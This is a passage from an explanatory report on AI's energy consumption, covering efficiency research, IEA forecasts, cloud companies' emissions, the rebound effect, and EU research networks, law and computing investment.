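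This approach is the closest to TAILOR's own programme of combining learning with reasoning, but it has the weakest evidence. TAILOR cites no energy measurements for it, and the recent tests of quantisation, distillation and compression described above all use neural networks. It may not save energy either, since searching for a solution that satisfies many rules can take a lot of computation. The Roadmap says that the need for large computers is even greater in research that combines different kinds of AI. For simple decisions, a list of rules almost certainly uses less energy than a neural network, but TAILOR offers no figures on whether symbolic methods can take over a useful share of the work of large language models.

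### Choosing a smaller model and a suitable machine

Users can also save energy by choosing a smaller existing model. *Small is Sufficient* (da Silva Barros, Giroire and colleagues, 2025) compared the best-scoring model for each of the most common AI tasks with a smaller one that scores nearly as well. On average, the smaller model used 65.8% less energy and performed 3.9% worse. The saving was 81% for speech recognition but only 18% for generating images, where the two models were about the same size.

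If everyone who uses a larger model switched to the efficient one for the same task, AI's energy use would fall by an estimated 27.8%, or 31.9 terawatt-hours worldwide in 2025. Savings for individual tasks would range from 1% to 98%. Average performance would rise by 4%, because some popular models are both larger and worse than the efficient choice. If everyone switched to the best-scoring model instead, energy use would more than double.

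The worldwide figure is much less certain than the comparison between pairs of models. Da Silva Barros and colleagues weighted the tasks by downloads from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, but someone may use a downloaded model once or a million times. People also can't download the leading commercial models, which handle a large share of all requests. For many models, the energy figure is an estimate based on the model's size.

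The choice of chip also affects how much energy training uses. Del Rey, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues (2023), in *How to use model architecture and training environment to estimate the energy*, trained five image classifiers to tell whether a square on a chessboard was empty. Training the smallest network, MobileNet V2, took 0.14 joules per image on a powerful chip in a computing centre. A mid-range chip in a desktop computer used 44% less, and an old, slow chip used 32% less. The powerful chip was busy only 23% of the time and still drew power while idle.

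The largest saving del Rey and colleagues report is 81%, with a drop of 0.013 in F1, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. The two runs they compared used the same mid-range chip and differed only in the network, although they attribute the saving to choosing both the network and the machine well. The task was also easy enough that the larger network scored 0.99 on the powerful chip, and at that level a drop of 0.013 can mean twice as many mistakes.

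Better software can save energy on the same chip. *Double-Exponential Increases in Inference Energy* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2024) measured the energy use of 1,200 image classifiers with standard software and with TensorRT, Nvidia's tool for speeding up trained models. TensorRT cut the energy per image by a factor of about four on average.

### Keeping fewer machines idle

Data centres keep spare machines running in case demand rises. Rossi and colleagues addressed this problem by forecasting demand, with funding from TAILOR. Two of them also co-wrote the Handbook's entry on sustainability. The team used twelve datasets of processor and memory use from Google and Alibaba data centres. Their neural network uses the past 24 hours of demand to predict demand for a five-minute period ten minutes ahead.

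An ordinary forecast gives a single number, so the operator always has to add a safety margin large enough for bad days. A Bayesian network gives a range of likely values, because some of its parameters are probability distributions instead of fixed numbers. If it predicts that demand will be 60% of capacity, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, reserving 68% covers demand 95 times out of 100. With a standard deviation of 15 points, the operator needs to reserve 85%. The operator can therefore keep a large reserve only when the forecast is uncertain.

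Serving more requests still requires reserving more machines. With a target of 95%, the Bayesian network trained on all twelve datasets covered processor demand 95.7% of the time and reserved 21.6% more capacity than customers used. With a target of 99%, it covered demand 98.0% of the time, but the surplus rose to 29.2%. An ordinary network with a margin adjusted to reach the same success rates had surpluses of 22.6% and 30.0%. The Bayesian method reduced the processor surplus by about one percentage point, but it did slightly worse than the ordinary network for memory at the higher target.

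Rossi and colleagues did not measure energy. A lower forecast saves electricity only if the operator switches off the unneeded machines or uses them for other work. The potential gain is also limited at a well-run company, because idle machines accounted for only about 8% of the energy that Google reported for a typical prompt.

### Green AI and the reporting of costs

These savings are visible only if researchers publish what their systems consume. In the 2019 paper "Green AI", Roy Schwartz and colleagues proposed that researchers report the computation they used alongside accuracy. They called the usual practice of pursuing higher accuracy regardless of computation "Red AI". In their formula, the computation needed for a result is proportional to E × D × H, where E is the computation needed to process one example, D is the size of the training dataset and H is the number of experiments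 with different settings. Research papers often describe only the best run, so readers can't tell how large H was.

Automated machine learning makes H very large because the software tries many combinations of algorithms and settings to find a good one. Tanja Tornede and colleagues applied Schwartz's idea to this field in *Towards Green Automated Machine Learning* (2023). They recommend designing tools that need fewer trials, for example by starting from settings that worked on similar data or stopping unpromising trials early. They also want researchers to share results so that others needn't repeat the same experiments, and propose including a sustainability checklist with every paper in the field.

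The FLOP count that Schwartz and colleagues wanted every paper to include is easy to compare between laboratories because it doesn't depend on the chip, but it predicts energy use imperfectly. In the chessboard experiment, NASNet Mobile needed 0.37 billion FLOP per image and Xception 2.96 billion, yet training either network took about 0.34 joules per image. Across the 1,200 classifiers that Yang and colleagues measured, FLOP and energy were strongly correlated (0.87), so the count is more useful for broad comparisons than for choosing between two particular models.

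Developers still do not routinely report energy use or emissions. Del Rey and colleagues note that Hugging Face encourages developers to publish the emissions from training, but that there is no standard method for measuring or reporting energy. In 2026, Lambert and Luccioni wrote that developers rarely report the energy used to make distilled or compressed models, or weigh it against the later savings.

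### Is AI using less energy per task?

In *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021; revised journal version 2023), Desislavov, Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo asked whether energy use was growing as fast as the models. They collected published data on image classifiers from 2012 to 2021 and on language models from 2017 onwards. They estimated the energy each model used per input by dividing the FLOP it needed by the FLOP per joule that Nvidia chips of the time could perform.

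In 2012, the image classifier AlexNet identified 56.5% of the pictures in a standard test correctly, using 1.4 billion FLOP per picture. The most accurate model of 2021 reached 90.2% but needed 1,040 billion. But a model from 2019 reached 79.1% with the same number of FLOP as AlexNet. Chips had also become more efficient. Desislavov and colleagues found that energy per input was still growing exponentially for the most accurate models, but that the trend across all image models was almost flat. They concluded that the models most people use, which typically appear a year or two after a breakthrough, could keep improving at nearly constant energy per use.

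Later measurements support part of this. Yang and colleagues repeated the calculation for their own classifiers and found that real energy use was about three times the estimate on average, and nearly 40 times in the worst cases. A uniform error would not affect the trend, but one that varies this much makes comparisons between individual models unreliable. They also found steeply diminishing returns. The first tenfold increase in energy raised accuracy from about 40% to 80%, the second added 7 percentage points and the third only 3. Newer large models were more accurate and newer small ones used less energy, but models that combined high accuracy with low energy use had improved more slowly.

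The energy chatbots use per prompt has fallen much faster than Desislavov and colleagues expected. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by Google's median text prompt fell by a factor of 33 in the year to May 2025, mainly because of better models and software.

Desislavov and colleagues warned that their conclusion held only if the number of uses stayed constant. They compared AI to cars, which have become more efficient while their number has grown. Total energy use also depends on the size of each task. Google cut the energy used per chat prompt 33-fold to 0.24 Wh, a saving of nearly 8 Wh. Hausfather estimates that a single request to a programming agent uses 150 Wh, which is as much as Google saved on about 20 chat prompts.

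## How has the concern fared as large models have grown?

AI uses much less energy per task than it did when TAILOR wrote the Roadmap, but its total electricity use has kept rising. The most widely used totals come from the International Energy Agency (IEA) and cover all data centres. The IEA's *Energy demand from AI* puts their use at about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's electricity. The IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* puts the 2025 total at 485 TWh, up 17%. Global electricity use grew by only 3% that year, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*, so the data centres' share rose to about 1.7%.

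Kauf (2026), in *Key questions on energy and AI*, a set of IEA slides, expects data centres built for AI to triple their electricity consumption between 2025 and 2030, and conventional ones to increase theirs by 40%. The IEA expects all data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, up from 485 TWh in 2025. These figures allow a rough estimate of AI's share. If AI-focused sites used A TWh in 2025, then 3A + 1.4 × (485 − A) = 950, so A is about 170 TWh, roughly a third of the total. By 2030 their share would be more than half. Consumption at AI-focused sites also grew by 50% in 2025, which means they caused about four-fifths of that year's increase.

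This estimate relies on rounded growth rates and leaves out AI that runs in ordinary data centres. Da Silva Barros and colleagues calculated a worldwide saving of 31.9 TWh, or 27.8%, which implies a smaller total for AI in 2025 of about 115 TWh.

In 2025 the IEA forecast that data centres would use 945 TWh of electricity in 2030, and its forecast has changed little since. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports a figure of about 1,000 TWh from the agency's November 2026 outlook. If electricity use doubles while emissions rise by 70%, emissions per kilowatt-hour fall by only 15%. Gas is expected to supply around 60% of data centres' electricity in the United States, coal nearly half in China, and renewables around 70% in the EU.

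Forecasts for later years vary much more. The scenarios for 2035 in the IEA's 2025 report range from about 700 TWh, if people adopt AI slowly, to more than 1,700 TWh.

### Were the early forecasts right?

Emma Strubell and colleagues warned about the energy used to train language models in their 2019 paper "Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP". Google's researchers later showed that its estimate for an automated design search was far too high, but the paper also covered ordinary training runs, and estimated that training the language model BERT took about 1.5 megawatt-hours (MWh). GPT-3, released in 2020, took about 1,290 MWh, according to a later paper by David Patterson and colleagues. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 310,000 MWh, or 240 times as much as GPT-3. The Grok figure is an outsider's estimate, but even a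 large error would not change the upward trend, so Strubell was right to worry about it.

Her paper also called for researchers to prioritize efficient hardware and algorithms and for academics to have fairer access to large computers, an awkward pair of requests that the Roadmap later made too.

In 2022, Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, responded optimistically to the concern in "The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink". They argued that combining efficient model designs, chips made for machine learning, efficient data centres and sites with clean electricity could cut the energy used in training up to 100-fold and its emissions up to 1,000-fold. They predicted that total emissions from training would fall by 2030 if the whole field adopted these practices. As evidence, they reported that machine learning had stayed below 15% of Google's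 energy use for three years.

The efficiency gains were larger than most people expected. The IEA finds that energy per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. But the 15% figure was weaker evidence than it looked, because a constant share of a growing total also grows. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that Google's electricity use in 2025 was about 3.5 times its 2019 level.

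Nobody outside the companies can check the forecast directly, because the companies do not publish their total emissions from training, and it could still come true by 2030. But single training runs have grown so much that emissions seem unlikely to plateau before then, unless companies train far fewer large models or power the training almost entirely with clean electricity. The forecast also covered only training, while much of the new demand comes from agents and other heavy uses of finished models.

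### What the companies report

Amazon, Microsoft and Google, the three largest cloud companies, all reported higher emissions for 2025. These are totals for whole companies, so they measure AI's effect only indirectly. *Amazon’s rising carbon footprint ‘not a one-year story,’ CSO says* (McDonnell, 2026) reports that Amazon's emissions rose from 69.5 to 80.8 million tonnes. That total includes a vast delivery business, so the 34% rise in Amazon's emissions from bought electricity is a better indicator of AI's effect. However, the company attributes that rise to electric deliveries as well as data centres, according to *Google, Amazon emissions rise sharply, driven by AI boom* (Holmberg, 2026).

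At Google, electricity use rose by 37% and emissions by 18%. Most of the extra emissions came from making hardware. Brandt (2026) reports in *Read our 11th annual Environmental Report* that supply-chain emissions grew by 25% while those from Google's own operations fell by 2%. The 2% fall supports Patterson's point about clean electricity, but it depends on market-based accounting, which credits Google for the clean power it buys.

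Microsoft's emissions show how much that accounting matters. Day (2026) reports in *Microsoft's emissions surged 25% in 2025 during data center boom* that they rose from 16 to 20 million tonnes. Smith and Nakagawa (2026), in *Responsibly building the AI future*, give two main causes: new data centres, and a pause in buying a kind of renewable energy certificate that does not lead to new power plants. They also say that emissions from bought energy went from nearly 2% of the total to 13%. This rise, from about 0.3 to 2.6 million tonnes, makes up more than half of the whole increase. Some of it reflects higher electricity use, and some reflects emissions that the certificates had previously hidden.

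### The rebound effect

Efficiency makes each task cheaper to run, which can lead people to run more tasks. This rebound effect can cancel part or all of the energy saving. Suppose a service handles a million tasks a day at 1 Wh each, or 1 MWh in total. Its engineers then cut the energy per task tenfold. If use stays the same, the service needs 0.1 MWh a day, but if use rises thirtyfold, it needs 3 MWh, three times the original amount.

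The improvement in efficiency may not have caused the whole increase in consumption. If people run 30 million tasks only because tasks became cheaper, the improvement did raise consumption. But if use would have grown twentyfold anyway because the models got better, the old technology would have needed 20 MWh. In that case the improvement saved 17 MWh, and the rebound was only the 1 MWh used for the last 10 million tasks. Total consumption is 3 MWh in both cases, so to measure the rebound, researchers need to know how much people would have used AI if its price had not fallen.

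The IEA's figures don't settle that, but they show that use has grown very fast. Major providers reported that their active users tripled in a year, while electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half. Electricity per user therefore fell by about half. If energy per task fell tenfold, each user must have used about five times as much AI, by running more tasks or heavier ones. This calculation is crude, since the same data centres also train models, but it fits the warning by Desislavov and colleagues that stable energy per use would not keep total energy use stable.

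Simple chat contributes little to the problem. The IEA calculates that using AI to answer every conventional internet search with a short text would take less than 4 TWh of electricity a year, under 1% of what data centres consume.

### Is the footprint small, or repaid elsewhere?

One reply to the concern is that AI's share is small, and that governments wanting to cut emissions quickly have larger sources to target. The IEA attributes less than 10% of the growth in global electricity demand from 2024 to 2030 to data centres, with industry, electric vehicles and air conditioning among the larger causes. It expects data centres to emit about 350 million tonnes in 2035, around 2% of emissions from the electricity sector.

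The bolder reply is that AI can save more energy than it uses. According to the IEA, well-documented uses such as tuning industrial processes could save over 13 exajoules of energy in 2035, or 3% of the world's final consumption. That is about 3,600 TWh, three times the data-centre use implied for that year by the agency's main 2025 scenario. In its slides, the IEA (2025) also says that data centres might emit up to 500 million tonnes in 2035, but that AI could cut emissions elsewhere by more than that.

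Both comparisons weigh an expected harm against a possible benefit. The savings depend on companies overcoming barriers to adoption, and progress has been slow. The IEA found that energy companies lack digital skills and that open data policies cover only 10% of global electricity consumption. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* describes AI infrastructure as growing faster than the reforms needed to support it.

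Economic growth could also cancel out the savings. The IEA estimates that growth from AI could raise world energy demand by 1–4% in 2035, compared with savings of 3%. The two percentages may not have quite the same base, but they are close enough that the net effect could be a rise or a fall in demand, even before counting the data centres. The agency adds that energy policy will matter much more than AI-driven growth.

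Google offers the most specific version of the offset argument. Brandt says that nine Google products helped others avoid an estimated 41 million tonnes in 2025, "roughly three times Google's own emissions". That ratio uses a narrower boundary for Google's footprint than the 18.8 million tonnes Holmberg reports, which would give a ratio of about 2.2. The 41 million tonnes also depends on a comparison with a world without the products, which nobody can observe.

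A more basic problem is that some of the nine products, such as smart thermostats, fuel-efficient routes in Google Maps and self-driving taxis, would save just as much if Google had built no large chatbots. The offset argument justifies more computing only where the extra computing produces the savings, which Google's total does not show.

Even if the global balance were favourable, data centres would still burden some places. They used 22% of Ireland's metered electricity in 2024, according to the country's statistics office, compared with a world average of 1.5%. The IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030* reports that about 140 proposed schemes in Britain could need 50 GW between them, 5 GW more than the current national peak. Developers will not build them all, since many projects never get past the proposal stage, but grid planners have to decide what to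 build before they know which will go ahead.

The IEA argues that new demand can raise electricity prices where supply is tight and lower them where a grid has spare capacity, because more customers then share the grid's fixed costs.

Water is harder to offset, because water restored in one river basin does not help people in another. Google's water consumption rose 34% to 10.9 billion gallons (about 41 million cubic metres) in 2025. For the first time, Microsoft replenished more water worldwide than it withdrew, but Smith and Nakagawa concede that "replenishing global volumes is not enough". They now want to restore more water in the areas where Microsoft withdraws it.

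### What became of the theme in European research

TAILOR and five other networks published a common research agenda in September 2023, announced in *The Joint Strategic Research Agenda (SRA)* (2023). A second version followed in 2024. The European Commission's *Networks of Excellence* describes it as covering nine challenges, with safe and reliable foundation models as a new priority. The description mentions the impact of these models on research and compliance with regulation, but not their energy use. It names only a few of the nine challenges, so the agenda itself may still address energy use. The Commission also lists a handbook of trustworthy AI among the networks' successes.

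ENFIELD, a network that began in September 2023, gave the subject much more prominence by making green AI one of its four research pillars, alongside adaptive, human-centric and trustworthy AI. By February 2025 it had 54 active research topics across the four pillars, one patent application and three datasets, according to CORDIS's *ENFIELD*. It planned more than 180 publications and was drafting a white paper on green and trustworthy AI.

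CORDIS states that the focus on Green AI "reduces AI's environmental footprint", but it reports no measured saving. Some of ENFIELD's work is also AI for sustainability rather than Green AI. One example is an agent that saves energy on a ship by managing the ship's energy use.

The 2025 ELIAS agenda is ambiguous in the same way. Its five pillars include "AI for a Sustainable Planet" and "AI for a Sustainable Society", and none has a title about AI's own footprint. But the agenda calls for "environmentally conscious" innovation, which could cover both using AI for sustainability and reducing the footprint of AI itself.

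Two smaller EU projects address the footprint more directly. SustainML, which started in 2022, set out to build a framework that helps developers consider energy use throughout a model's life and avoid wasteful designs. MANOLO, which started in 2024, develops tools for training and running lighter models with less data, both in data centres and on devices. Their aims are close to the efficient methods listed in the Roadmap. Sustainability therefore remains a research subject, though it is now often treated as separate from trustworthy AI rather than as part of it.

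### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model". Developers who do not know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

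Developers must give the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or national authorities on request, but they need not publish it. Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model in the earlier example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so an open version would normally be exempt.

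A voluntary 2025 code of practice makes the duty more precise. Its documentation form covers the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours, but for inference it covers only the amount of computation a benchmark task takes. A regulator could use these figures to compare two models but would not learn how much electricity either one uses in a year.

Data centres fall under a separate law, the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023. Every year, operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment must report their energy and water use, waste heat and share of renewable energy. The first reports were due in September 2024. The Commission publishes combined figures, which do not separate AI from other computing.

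Neither law fully covers the energy AI uses. The AI Act applies to models wherever developers train them, but it does not cover the total energy of their use. The directive covers that energy only inside the EU and does not separate it from data centres' other energy use. The IEA expects the United States and China, where the directive does not apply, to account for nearly 80% of the growth in data-centre electricity use to 2030. In 2026 the agency was still calling for "more systematic energy consumption disclosures" from technology companies.

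### More computers for Europe

The Roadmap's other request has had far more money behind it. In 2025 the Commission set out to at least triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. By late that year it had selected 19 "AI factories", public computing centres for researchers and companies. It also proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. At the Jülich research centre, the JUWELS machine that TAILOR cited now has a successor, JUPITER, with about 24,000 graphics processors, some six times as many as JUWELS.

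With 700 W chips and a PUE of 1.2, one gigafactory would draw 84 MW, and five running all year would use about 3.7 TWh. The real figure would be higher, since the newest chips draw more than 700 W and the rest of each server needs power too. The IEA expects Europe's data centres to use over 45 TWh more in 2030 than they did in 2024, so most of the growth would come from other sites. The Energy Efficiency Directive sets a target for the EU's total energy consumption, but neither it nor the AI Act limits data centres' share of that total.
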